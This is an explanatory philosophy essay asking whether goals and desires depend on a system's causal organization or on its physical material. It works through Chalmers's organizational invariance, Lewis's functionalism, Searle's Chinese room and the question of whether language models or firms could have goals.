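# Are goals and values preserved by a system's organization, like computation, or tied to its material, like wetness?

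## What does it mean to ask whether a goal is like computation or like wetness?

People explain one another's behaviour by citing goals, preferences, values and intentions, as in "she is running because she wants to catch the train". They talk the same way about animals, companies, chess programs and, increasingly, AI systems. Philosophers of mind disagree about what has to be true of a thing for such talk to be literally correct. One view is that only organization matters, meaning how the thing's parts affect one another, so the parts could be neurons, transistors or anything else that interacts in the same way. A rival view is that the physical material (the substrate) matters too, so a computer could copy a mind's organization exactly and still want nothing.

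The best-known image for the rival view comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle wrote that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm "will leave us all drenched" (retellings usually say "wet"), or that a simulated fire will burn the neighbourhood down. He saw no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His argument was about understanding, but he meant it to cover every mental state that is about something, including desires and intentions.

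Some simulations are the real thing. Russell and Norvig (2003), in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* of their AI textbook, observe that most people are comfortable saying that a computer simulation of addition is addition, and that a simulated chess game is a chess game. This raises the question of whether mental processes are more like storms or more like sums. They also mention that a Hollywood storm, made with sprinklers and wind machines, does wet the actors, so being a simulation isn't what makes the computer's storm dry. The film crew copies the water without the meteorology, while the programmer copies only the pattern of the weather. The remaining question is which properties are preserved when someone copies only the pattern.

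### Organization, defined

The philosopher David Chalmers made this question precise in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in the *Journal of Cognitive Science* in 2011. He defines a system's causal topology as the pattern of interaction among its parts, leaving out what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work. A property is an organizational invariant if every change that preserves the causal topology also preserves the property. Moving or stretching the system preserves its causal topology. So does replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, such as a neuron with a silicon chip that has the same inputs and outputs, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

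Most properties can be lost even when a system's causal topology stays the same. Chalmers points out that an aeroplane moved to the ground keeps its causal topology but is no longer flying, because flying depends on height. If you replace the parts of a gut with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, it eventually stops breaking down food, so it is no longer digesting. If you squash a tube of toothpaste into a sphere or fill it with peanut butter, it is no longer a tube of toothpaste.

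Chalmers turns this into a test for simulations. If a property is an organizational invariant, a computer model with the right causal topology replicates it, meaning that the model really has the property. Otherwise the model only simulates it. A computer model of addition really adds, because addition doesn't depend on any particular material, but a model of a hurricane isn't a hurricane, because wind and air are part of what a hurricane is.

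The test is worth little unless there is a fact about which computations a physical object is carrying out. Searle doubted that there is, and argued that under a suitable reading his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers answers with a condition for implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical thing that carries it out. The simplest case is a finite-state automaton, which is just a list of possible inputs, internal states and outputs, plus rules of the form

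(S, I) → (S′, O′)

Each rule means that if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the automaton if there is a mapping f from its physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones under which the system follows every rule. It follows a rule if, whenever it is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ and produce an output o′, with f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′.

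### One thermostat, built three ways

A thermostat is about the smallest thing that anyone has seriously credited with a goal. Suppose one is meant to hold a room near 20 degrees Celsius. Call the room cold below 19 degrees, warm above 21, and mild in between. The thermostat has two internal states, ON and OFF, and six rules:

| State | Input | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | cold | ON | call for heat |
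| OFF | mild | OFF | no call |
| OFF | warm | OFF | no call |
| ON | cold | ON | call for heat |
| ON | mild | ON | call for heat |
| ON | warm | OFF | no call |

The thermostat needs internal states only because of the rows for mild temperatures. At 20 degrees, its next action depends on whether it was already calling for heat.

The traditional way to build this uses a strip of two metals that shrink at different rates as they cool. The strip bends until it closes an electrical contact, and a small magnet holds the contact shut until the strip has warmed well past that point. A newer version uses a sensor and a few transistors, and feeds some of the output back so that the circuit keeps its last state through the mild band. The third version is a clerk with a dial to read, a button to hold down or release, and a card listing the six rules. The clerk keeps a counter on the desk, face up for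 ON and face down for OFF. The clerk doesn't need to know that the dial shows a temperature, or what the button does.

All three implement the same automaton. The mapping f assigns the same formal state, ON, to a closed contact, a high voltage and a counter lying face up, and the table has no entry for metal, silicon or cardboard.

Both "every rule" and "reliably" matter. A lamp with a loose wire might happen to flicker on and off in step with the thermostat all through one Tuesday. It still does not implement the table, because it would have stayed on if the room had warmed up an hour early. Chalmers deals with the wall in the same way. Someone can always draw up a mapping afterwards that fits the sequence of states an object did go through, but the condition also covers the transitions that never came up. This is very demanding for a large computation. A machine with a thousand components,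 each able to take ten values, has 10^1000 possible overall states, and an arbitrary object would have to get the transition right from every one of them.

Six rules are another matter. Plenty of objects satisfy a table that small, and Chalmers grants that every physical system implements some trivial automaton. He also grants that digestion implements a computation; his point is that digestion isn't digestion *because* it does so, whereas he thinks a mind is a mind because of the computation it implements. So nobody gets anywhere by pointing out that a goal-seeking system computes. They would have to show that it has its goal in virtue of the computing. (There is a separate dispute about whether his condition fits scientific practice. Frances Egan (2012) argues that the models cognitive scientists actually build typically do not satisfy it. The thermostat does, which is enough for present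 purposes.)

Whether two systems have the same organization also depends on the level of detail. The three thermostats are alike only at the level of the table. At a finer level, the clerk contains a human brain, whose causal topology is nothing like that of a metal strip. Chalmers allows that a system has causal topology at many levels, and for minds he picks a level fine enough to determine what causes behaviour, which in a brain is probably the neurons or something a little coarser. If organization is defined at that level, the organizational view of goals implies that a copy of a system's detailed organization would have the same goals, at least so far as goals depend on what is inside the system. It doesn't imply that two systems share a goal because they behave alike.

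Warming the room is not an organizational invariant, although the thermostats' control structure is. None of the three thermostats warms the room by itself. The room warms up when a thermostat's output is connected to a boiler and goes cold when it is disconnected, but all six rules hold either way. Stevan Harnad (2012) makes this point in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a reply to Chalmers, arguing that a computer simulation of a furnace can heat only a simulated house.

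Flying and warming are not organizational properties, even if we extend the boundary of the plane or the thermostat to include the surrounding air. Matthew Piper (2011), in the master's thesis *The "Human Mental State Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False*, objects that Chalmers's own examples do change the causal organization, because grounding a plane removes the airflow that was holding it up and a metal gut lacks the activity of the enzymes. That seems right if the air counts as part of the system, and it makes the examples less tidy than Chalmers suggests. But we could count the boiler and the room's air as parts of the thermostat, then replace them with a computer that models them and sends the dial the readings a real room would have sent. If the model is detailed enough, the computer preserves every dependency without warming any air.

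The wider system still pushes a quantity back each time it drifts away from a set value. That quantity was a temperature in the original room, but in the modified system it is a number in a computer's memory.

### Which of these is the thermostat's goal?

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. According to the blog post *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), he held that a thermostat has three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. Searle found this absurd. He asked his readers to think hard about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, ones that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure. He acknowledged that he was asserting without argument that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. On his account,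 we ascribe beliefs and goals to tools because they extend our own purposes, so the goal of a warm room belongs to whoever set the dial.

"The thermostat's goal" can mean the outcome, a room at 20 degrees, or the thermostat's being directed at that outcome, whatever that involves. The outcome depends on material, since it requires actual warm air. But McCarthy and Searle disagree about the directedness, not the outcome. A person can want to be warm while freezing, and the wanting itself doesn't have to be warm. Similarly, a thermostat wired to a dead boiler keeps signaling for heat.

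This somewhat weakens the storm image, at least as applied to goals. A simulated thermostat heats nothing, but that doesn't show it lacks the goal of heating something, since it might have the goal and fail to achieve it. The organizational view isn't established either, because only a pattern of switching has been shown to carry over from the strip to the transistors to the clerk. The two sides disagree about whether being directed at an outcome consists in a pattern of that kind (no doubt a far richer one in any interesting case) or requires physical causal powers that no program supplies, as Searle holds.

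If someone reconnects the dial to a float in a water tank and the button to the valve that fills it, the clerk can follow the same card in the same office, and the system will now keep the tank full. Daniel Dennett (1981) made much the same observation about the thermostat in *True Believers*, noting that a control mechanism this simple works just as well when attached to different equipment. So even if the card and the clerk determine that the system is directed at some goal, whether that goal is a warm room or a full tank depends on what the dial and button are connected to.

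### Neither computation nor wetness

The contrast between computation and wetness doesn't cover every case, because some properties aren't settled by either a system's organization or its material. Chalmers makes an explicit exception for mental properties that depend partly on the environment. A person who knows that it is raining no longer knows it once they are moved somewhere dry, though nothing in their head need have changed at that moment. Other properties depend on history. Russell and Norvig contrast artificial urea, which chemists accept as urea because it has the right physical properties, with artificial Château Latour, an example they take from Dennett. A wine could be chemically indistinguishable from Château Latour and still not be one, because it wasn't made in the right place in the right way. An exact copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso either. Some philosophers think goals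 depend on history or surroundings in a comparable way.

Multiple realizability, which means that one property can occur in several different materials, is a much weaker condition than organizational invariance. Gas boilers, electric coils and wood stoves all warm rooms, so warming a room is multiply realizable, but copying only a stove's pattern will not warm one. Harnad gives the example that synthetic hearts pump blood but computational hearts do not. Searle accepts that Martians might have minds although their brains are made of different stuff, and he compares this to the empirical question of whether something with a chemistry unlike chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. But he denies that running a program could ever be enough by itself to produce a mind.

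Someone who shows that a silicon device could have goals has not shown that its program would give it those goals. Likewise, proving that programs are never enough to produce goals would leave open whether goals require neurons.

Wetness is a relation between a liquid and a surface, not quite the simple inner quality that the comparison suggests. Water spreads over clean glass but beads up on wax. So calling goals "intrinsic, like wetness" is useful if it means that they depend on the physical make-up of the things involved. It can't sensibly mean that a thing has its goals independently of everything else. Searle uses "intrinsic" differently, to mean that whether a system has a mind must not be up to an observer. An organizational property can meet that requirement too, since whether the clerk's office implements the six rules is as objective as whether the room is warm.

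Finally, goals, desires, preferences, values and intentions are different kinds of state. A goal, in the broadest sense, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed toward. A desire for something disposes its owner to bring it about and, on some accounts, to think and feel in certain ways about it. A preference ranks one option above another. A value is a standard that its holder endorses and uses to judge outcomes and the holder's own desires. An intention is a commitment to a particular action, and it settles what to do, which desires may leave open. Many people would say that the thermostat has a goal, but hardly any of them would say that it values warmth or intends to heat the room. It could well be that goals in the broad sense are a matter of organization while valuing requires something more.

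## Why would a goal survive a change of material?

Functionalists think a state counts as a desire because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. If they are right, it is easy to see how a goal could survive a change of material, because a new part that does the old part's causal work preserves the role, and so the goal. It is much harder to define a goal's role without circularity and to decide how much biological detail to include in it.

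### Defining a desire by its job

The philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis arrived at role definitions independently in the 1960s. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, quotes Armstrong's formula, on which a mental state is primarily a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". In some cases it is also one that a certain sort of stimulus is apt to bring about. Given a definition like that, Lewis thought, physiology could leave us no choice about what a desire is:

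1. The desire is the state that occupies role R (from the meaning of the word).
2. Neural state N is the state that occupies role R (from physiology).
3. So the desire is neural state N.

The circle appears as soon as anyone tries to write R down. A novelist who wants to finish her book goes to her desk only if she believes that working there will help her finish it. If she believed her best chapters came to her in dreams, she would go to bed instead, with the same desire. So the definition of the desire has to mention beliefs, and the definition of a belief has to mention desires for the same reason.

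Lewis's solution was to define all the states at once. He imagines a detective in a country house explaining that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has told the listeners who X, Y and Z are, but they understand the names because X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who fit the story as X, Y and Z, the listeners have to conclude that X is Plum.

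Everyday psychology works the same way on his account, with mental words in place of X, Y and Z. Here is a very small theory of the novelist, with three unexplained names in it:

- Light from the unfinished manuscript tends to put her into state d, or keep her in it.
- Mornings at the desk that end with more pages than they began with tend to put her into state b.
- When she is in both d and b, they tend to cause state i.
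- State i tends to make her legs carry her to the desk and her fingers press the keys.
- Light from the finished manuscript tends to put an end to d.

It isn't hard to guess that d is the desire to finish the book, b the belief that mornings at the desk get it written, and i the intention to go and write. But the list contains no mental words. Call the whole list T[d, b, i]. Swapping the names for variables gives

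∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

which says that some three states are related in this way. The desire is then the first member of the one triple that satisfies T, the belief is the second and the intention is the third. Nobody needs to understand one of them already in order to define the others.

Five sentences are far too few, and plenty of things that want nothing could satisfy them. Lewis would include every platitude about mental states, stimuli and movements that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. Some of these will be wrong, so he requires only that most of them be true. The mental words are also defined together, so nothing can have a desire without having the other mental states. A thermostat may have a goal in the broadest sense, but it has no desires on this definition, because nothing in it functions as a belief about how to reach that goal.

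The definition leaves open what sort of thing the three states are. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis mentions neural activity, currents on a silicon chip and a huge collection of beer cans as candidates, though he thinks we know enough to rule out the chip and the cans in our own case. He also holds that the word "pain" names whatever state occupies the role, which might be one state in humans and another in Martians. So if silicon replaced the novelist's neurons, he would have to say that a different state was now her desire to finish the book. But she would still be in a state that plays that role for her, which is surely what people mean when they ask whether she still wants to finish it.

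### The argument from copying

Chalmers combines these role definitions with his notion of causal topology. He divides mental properties into psychological ones, such as belief, learning and perception, which are characterized by their causal role, and phenomenal ones, which are characterized by how they feel. If Lewis is right about desires, they are psychological. He argues that psychological properties depend on the pattern of interaction among a system's states. Two systems with the same causal topology share that pattern, so they have the same psychological properties.

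If a goal is defined by its role, it almost trivially survives a change of material that preserves that role. Anyone who denies that a copy of the novelist would want to finish her book has to reject this definition and say what else wanting involves.

Chalmers's exception for the environment applies here too. If the copy's sensors are connected to nothing, its desire is perhaps a different one, because there is no actual manuscript for it to be about. Chalmers points out that a brain has the same limitation.

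Harnad rejects the inference from organization to mind, and treats a simulated mind like his simulated furnace. He says a computer running a simulation does have a causal structure, but the wrong one, because it belongs to the hardware and not to the thing simulated. Chalmers grants that a program on paper is only symbols. But a running computer is a physical system whose voltages affect one another much as neurons do, and he thinks this real causation could give it a mind.

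Which of them is right about goals depends on what a description of a goal's role has to include. Any description of what a furnace does has to include heating, and a pattern of voltages doesn't heat a house. The little theory of the novelist includes light, legs and keys as inputs and outputs but doesn't specify the material in between, so anything with the right pattern will do there. Harnad doubts that the middle can be separated from the inputs and outputs like this. He suspects that sensing and moving are most of what a brain does "through and through", and that a purely computational core with sensors and limbs attached may not be possible. This is an empirical question, as he says himself.

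In a note added to his paper in 2011, Chalmers is more cautious. He restricts his claim to what the laws of nature guarantee, which leaves it possible in principle for a system to have the same organization but no consciousness. He also says that computation alone can't fully explain states that are about something, because he thinks they depend partly on experience and environment. Goals are about something, so on his later view even wanting to finish a book may take more than a state with the right role, and the case that a copy has that goal would rest partly on showing that the copy has experiences.

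### The novelist, one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes how a brain's neurons might be replaced with chips. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that has converters, which turn incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital signals and turn the chip's output back into electrical and chemical form. When they replace the neuron next to it, they can remove the converters between the two chips and connect them directly. They continue until no neurons are left. Each chip does the local job of the neuron it replaced, so the pattern of interaction never changes.

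Suppose the novelist has this done over a winter. The unfinished manuscript still puts her into some state that, together with her beliefs about how books get written, sends her to the desk. She turns down invitations. If a friend shows her that she gets more done in the library, she starts going there, as you would expect of someone who wants the book finished rather than someone with a habit of sitting at a desk.

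Could the novelist secretly have stopped wanting to finish her book? Searle imagined a similar case with vision. As silicon replaces the patient's neurons, the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support this new desire. The remaining neurons are a subset of those that supported the patient's ordinary thoughts, and they are doing just what they did before. Searle would hardly attribute the desire to the chips. For the same reason, the novelist can't come to loathe her book while her fingers keep typing.

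That argument works well against the claim that a new goal is hidden behind the old behaviour. It works less well against the objection that her desire lapses and nothing replaces it, because a missing desire doesn't need a place in the system. A functionalist can then only ask what the lapse consists of, given that she still reacts to every obstacle, temptation and piece of news as she would have before. The most likely answer is that wanting involves feeling something, and that the feeling has gone.

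### If wanting requires feeling

Some theories of desire do say this. If they are right, the role argument isn't enough, and we would also need to know whether feeling survives the replacement. Chalmers has two thought experiments meant to show that it does.

Suppose the all-silicon version of a person feels nothing. Then as silicon replaces the neurons, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end a whole field of experience, which would be unlike anything else in nature. If it fades, someone partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, watches a basketball game and exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. Joe reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything he feels, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe of a rational, conscious being. People who deny their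 own blindness are also badly wrong about their experience, but unlike Joe, they have an impairment in how they form beliefs.

The dancing qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience) also covers the possibility that a silicon copy of a person has different experiences rather than none. Suppose the person sees red where the copy sees blue. Replacing the person's parts with silicon a tenth at a time takes ten steps, and ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between red and blue. So at least one step must change the experience by enough to notice. Now suppose the silicon version of that tenth is installed in the person's head as a backup circuit, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth makes an apple on the desk look red, then blue, then red again. The person is looking straight at the apple but notices nothing, because their functioning hasn't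 changed.

Harnad's main objection is that Chalmers's own setup rules out any report of a change. Both circuits must by hypothesis produce the same outputs, so nobody would report a change even if the switch turned off all feeling. Calling the difference too "thin" to matter assumes that noticing is functional, when noticing is itself something we feel.

This seems right as a point of logic, and Chalmers grants that his arguments establish plausibility, not proof. But Harnad's position also has a problem. The molecules in everyone's brain change all the time while the brain's function stays the same. If experience depended on such details, ours might be changing right now without our noticing, and Chalmers sees no principled reason why a switch to silicon should matter when those changes don't. So it is hard to justify denying that the novelist's copy feels what she feels, though nobody has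 shown that it must.

### How much of a neuron belongs to the role?

The surgery would work only if a chip could do a neuron's job. The philosopher of neuroscience Rosa Cao doubts that anything very unlike a neuron could. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that the brain's functions involve much more than cells sending each other pulses. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, which diffuses through the tissue. Support cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviours, including startle responses. A neuron also changes as it works, which affects how it will respond next time. The brain evolved in a way that made metabolism and signalling hard to separate. A replacement part that could do all of this at the right speed might have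 to be very like a living cell.

Chalmers can accept this and keep his principle. If the support cells matter, they are part of the organization, and the surgeons replace them too. If silicon can't do the job at all, then no silicon system has the brain's organization, and the principle still holds because it applies only to systems that do. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with invariance, which says only that the same organization brings the same mental state, not that two different materials can ever have the same organization. So they could agree that a perfect copy of the novelist would want to finish the book. But Cao doubts that anyone could make one out of very different material, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists her among several recent critics who question whether mental states occur in different materials as often as philosophers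 have assumed.

A less detailed copy of a brain might still be good enough. The essay *Is the mind a program?* sets out two conditions for simulating a brain on a computer. The description that the computer runs has to be simple enough to run, since no classical computer on Earth could simulate a brain at anything near the level of atoms or molecules. It also has to be causally closed, meaning that what happens next in the description never depends on details it leaves out. The simpler the description, the harder it is to meet the second condition. For example, if nitric oxide affects which neurons fire, a simulation that includes only firing will become inaccurate.

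But a simulation can be wrong about neurons and still preserve a goal. Chalmers points out that brains are noisy, and that a simulation that departs from what a brain actually did can still do what that brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. The novelist's copy could write different sentences from hers every day for a year and still want to finish the book.

Cao's pessimism is about a whole brain with the full range of human mental states. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, since far fewer functional properties matter. Some goals could also depend on only a few such properties, such as a chess program's goal of winning, if it has one. Wanting to finish a novel probably depends on many more, because it is connected to so much else that the novelist believes and cares about.

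### A language model isn't a copy of anybody

Invariance only carries a goal over from one system to another with the same organization, so it says nothing about whether a language model has goals. A language model is an artificial neural network trained on text, and it doesn't have the organization of any brain, so there is no goal-haver for it to inherit a goal from. (If a language model did have a goal, the principle would imply that the same model running on different chips has it as well.)

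A system built quite differently from us might still have something that plays the role a goal plays in us. Philosophers disagree about how much its internal structure matters. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines a humanoid robot with a "next-generation GPT-powered brain" whose outputs depend on its inputs exactly as a person's do. Mainstream functionalists deny or at least doubt that the robot has a mind, because its internal wiring isn't like ours. Input-output functionalists, including Pelczar, think the wiring is irrelevant and that the robot's mind is just like the person's. Present-day language models don't come close to matching a person's inputs and outputs, and Pelczar doesn't think we can yet judge that they are cognitive agents, though he says we should consider the possibility.

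He counts Lewis and Armstrong as input-output functionalists, which isn't obviously fair to Lewis. Even the five-line theory of the novelist requires three separate inner states, two of which combine to cause the third. Suppose someone sets a language model to finish a half-written novel, working in many steps with a file of notes. To satisfy the theory, the model must do more than produce chapters. It must have an internal state that plays the role of d, which persists while the model's information about how to proceed changes and combines with that information to produce the next step. If the notes list chapter nine as already written in another folder, a model with such a state should fetch it. Fetching it would be some evidence of a state like d, but a model without a separate state of this kind might produce the same text, so looking inside would help.

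The role could be defined in as much detail as the causal topology that Chalmers wants to copy, which goes down to roughly the level of neurons. Copying more detail than necessary does no harm, but a definition that detailed would deny goals to anything with a different nervous system. Cao's notes describe a related argument from the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale about pain in humans and octopuses. If we describe the two brains as coarsely as we describe pain in everyday talk, they have about as much in common as the pains do. In finer detail, both the brains and the pains differ. So whether a person and an octopus share a mental state depends on how closely we compare them.

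One model discussed in Egan's *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* (2012) explains how a Tunisian desert ant gets home by saying that it computes the displacement vector to its nest. A robot could fit that description without having anything like the ant's neurons. Egan thinks that which physical differences count depends on what the user of the computation can tell apart. The quantum states of a rock might happen to mirror addition, but nobody could use the rock as a calculator, because nobody could tell those states apart. The same rule would work quite well for goals. A change in nitric oxide belongs in the description of the novelist's goal if it alters what she goes on to do about her book, but not if nothing in her responds to it.

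Lewis's standard is fairly coarse, since his platitudes contain no neuroscience and he wanted to allow that they might apply to space aliens. He also thought a state can deserve the name if it nearly occupies the role, though how near it must come is vague. If a language model had a state that filled about half the role of a desire, we could know everything about the model and still have no definite answer to whether it wants anything.

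### Firms

Sceptics about functionalism often imagine minds made of strange parts. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to interact the way neurons in a brain do. Many people find it absurd that this would produce a mind. Chalmers thinks this reaction shows little, because it is just as surprising that 100 billion neurons produce one.

Firms are a more realistic example, and they replace their parts all the time. A company can keep a plan to enter the Brazilian market for ten years while everyone who worked on it leaves, as long as their replacements do roughly what they did. The plan also behaves rather like d. Together with a sales forecast, it leads to hiring, and when the forecast changes, the firm hires different people without giving up the plan.

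The plan needn't even be one that most of the people in charge agree with. Suppose that three directors accept that they should launch a product if customers want it and the firm can build it in time, and otherwise not:

| Director | Do customers want it? | Can we build it in time? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

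If the board votes on each of the two reasons and lets the results decide, the firm launches, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that aren't simply the majority view of its members.

A firm isn't organized like a brain, so, like a language model, it can have goals only by filling the role. Hardly anyone thinks that a firm feels its ambitions, so someone who agrees that the company really aims to launch the product has accepted a goal without feeling, unless they say that the goal really belongs to the firm's people. But only one of the three directors supported the plan, though all three accepted the voting procedure that produced it.

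## Why might a goal need particular physical causal powers?

On a functionalist view, any state that does a desire's work is a desire. Searle thinks this leaves out what makes a desire real. He holds that some physical things can want, much as some can digest, because of their physical make-up, and that no program can give this ability to a machine that lacks it. He argued the case mainly for understanding. With wanting in its place, his position goes like this:

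1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A desire has content. It is about something, and some outcomes would satisfy it while others wouldn't.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is never enough to give anything content.
4. So running a program is never enough to make anything want something (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Brains do produce desires, by means of their particular biological powers.
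6. So anything that wants must have powers equal to the brain's in this respect, and a program won't supply them (from 4 and 5).
7. Besides, an object runs a program only relative to someone who interprets it that way.

Steps 1 to 6 date from 1980, and Searle added step 7 in 1990. Step 7 would count against computational accounts of desire even if step 3 were false.

### The Chinese room

Step 3 rests on a thought experiment that Searle aimed at Roger Schank's story program at Yale. Told that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant, a program of this kind can answer that he didn't eat it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass Chinese back. He doesn't know that they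 call what they send in stories and questions, or that they call his replies answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He has everything that the program gives a computer, so he concludes that a computer running it doesn't understand either.

The room could also produce answers to questions about itself. Suppose someone passes in the Chinese for "What would you most like to do?" and the rules lead Searle to return the Chinese for "Visit my sister in Harbin". If running the program were enough for having that wish, Searle would have it. But he has no sister in Harbin, and he would most like to do something else.

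The usual response, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands, or in this case wants to go to Harbin. Searle answers that if the man memorized the rules, did all the work in his head and left the room, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't want to go.

But something inside a person can work towards an outcome that the person doesn't want. A transplant patient's immune system attacks the new kidney while the patient hopes to keep it. So the fact that Searle doesn't want to visit Harbin doesn't show that nothing inside him does. He complains that the systems reply assumes that the system understands, and that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand things too, since we can describe it as processing information. He is right that the reply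 gives no reason to think that the system has a wish, but it still blocks his argument.

Wanting also differs from understanding in that it should lead to action, so the original room is a poor test of it. A system could show that it understood a story just by answering questions, but a wish to visit Harbin should lead to attempts to go there, and the room makes none. The robot reply, from Yale, addresses this by giving the computer a camera, arms and legs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. He doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, or that some of those he returns drive the motors.

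Suppose the robot walks to the station, finds that the train isn't running, and takes a bus to Harbin. Searle, inside the robot, doesn't intend it to go there. He also says that the robot itself has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program. He admits that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with mental states until we learned how it worked. After that we would see it as a mechanical dummy, because we could explain its behaviour without mental states.

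But that explanation can't be the whole reason. A complete account of the novelist's neurons would also explain her walk to the desk, and nobody would conclude from it that she didn't want to write. To treat the two cases differently, Searle needs step 5, the claim that her neurons produce a real desire and the robot's rules don't.

### Original, derived and as-if goals

Philosophers often distinguish original, derived and as-if intentionality, and this distinction helps show what Searle should say about the robot's trip. A woman who wants milk has original intentionality, because her desire is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. Her shopping list is also about milk, but only because people use those marks to mean milk, so its intentionality is derived. If someone says that a river wants to reach the sea, the intentionality is as-if, because the speaker is using a metaphor and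 nothing in the river is about anything.

Searle's 1980 paper draws the distinction without using all these labels. In these terms, the thermostat's goal is "derived", since he credits it to whoever set the dial. But if a faulty sensor keeps steering a robot vacuum cleaner back to a sunny patch of carpet, nobody chose that destination, so Searle would have to call the goal "as-if".

### What would the brain's powers add?

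Searle compares intentionality, which includes wanting, with lactation and photosynthesis. A computer simulation of either process produces no milk or sugar. He expects wanting to depend on biochemistry much as those processes do, though not necessarily on our biochemistry.

Step 6 is weaker than it sounds. Searle himself calls it trivial that any mechanism producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and this requirement doesn't specify which powers matter. With lactation, we know what to look for. A steel udder that gave milk would have the relevant power, however little it resembled a cow. It's less clear what a machine with the power to want should produce. If it should produce organized movement towards an outcome, the robot on the bus to Harbin already does. Searle would say it should produce content, including what he calls conditions of satisfaction and a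 direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. But the dispute is about whether a programmed machine could have content of its own, so the comparison with milk doesn't help to settle it.

### The program and the machine that runs it

Chalmers distinguishes a program on paper from a running computer, and that distinction also applies here. An orchestra makes sound even though the score it plays from is silent. Similarly, steps 1 to 3 show at most that a program on paper has no goals.

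Searle had partly anticipated this. He grants that a running program has one causal power, that of producing the next stage of the formalism. The hardware has other powers, but he thinks they can't be what matters to an advocate of strong AI, because the same program could run on hardware without them, such as water pipes or a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum described, made from toilet paper and small stones. These other powers are like the violins in the orchestra example, which produce the sound but aren't guaranteed by the score.

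Chalmers and Searle agree that running the right program guarantees a pattern in which each state causes the next. Chalmers thinks the right pattern is enough for a mind, but Searle thinks it leaves out the content. According to Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's course notes on Searle, he takes this as a logical truth, because the same symbols and rules can be interpreted in endless ways. The six rules on the clerk's card, for example, could be used to warm a room or fill a tank. But a card connected to a boiler does warm the room, whatever anyone takes its symbols to mean. When some of the states are signals to a boiler or a motor, the power to produce the next state is the power to control something.

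### Is computation in the eye of the beholder?

Step 7 comes from Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). Searle starts from the textbook definition of computation as the manipulation of symbols. The concepts of a symbol, and of two marks being the same symbol, aren't part of physics, so he concludes that people assign computations to physical things rather than discover them there. In The New York Review of Books he presented this as an extension of the Chinese room, which was meant to show that meaning isn't intrinsic to symbols. The new argument was meant to show that symbols aren't intrinsic to physics.

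Suppose the novelist's wish to finish her book were a computation. If Searle is right, whether she had the wish would then depend on how someone interpreted her brain. That would be absurd, and also circular, because only a creature with a mind can interpret anything.

The argument depends on the claim that anyone can assign a computation to a physical system. Hilary Putnam gave a well-known argument for a similar claim in 1988. In a machine table with no inputs, state A leads to state B, B to C, and so on. A rock, like any object whose exact physical state never repeats, can go through these states in order. If we call its first state between 12:00 and 12:10 A, its second B and its third C, it has done what the table requires. If going through the states in such a table were enough for wanting to finish a novel, the rock would want to finish one.

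Chalmers gives the same answer as he gave about Searle's wall: Putnam has described only what the rock happened to do, not what it would have done in other states. His machine with a thousand components shows how much that leaves out. Each of its 10^1000 overall states has its own rule, and each rule picks out one successor from another 10^1000 possibilities. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states obeys all the rules at less than

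1 / (10^1000)^(10^1000) = 1 / 10^(10^1003)

Someone who chose the mapping afterwards could try many different ones. But Chalmers also suggests that each part of the formal state should correspond to a separate physical region of the object, which greatly limits the choice of mappings.

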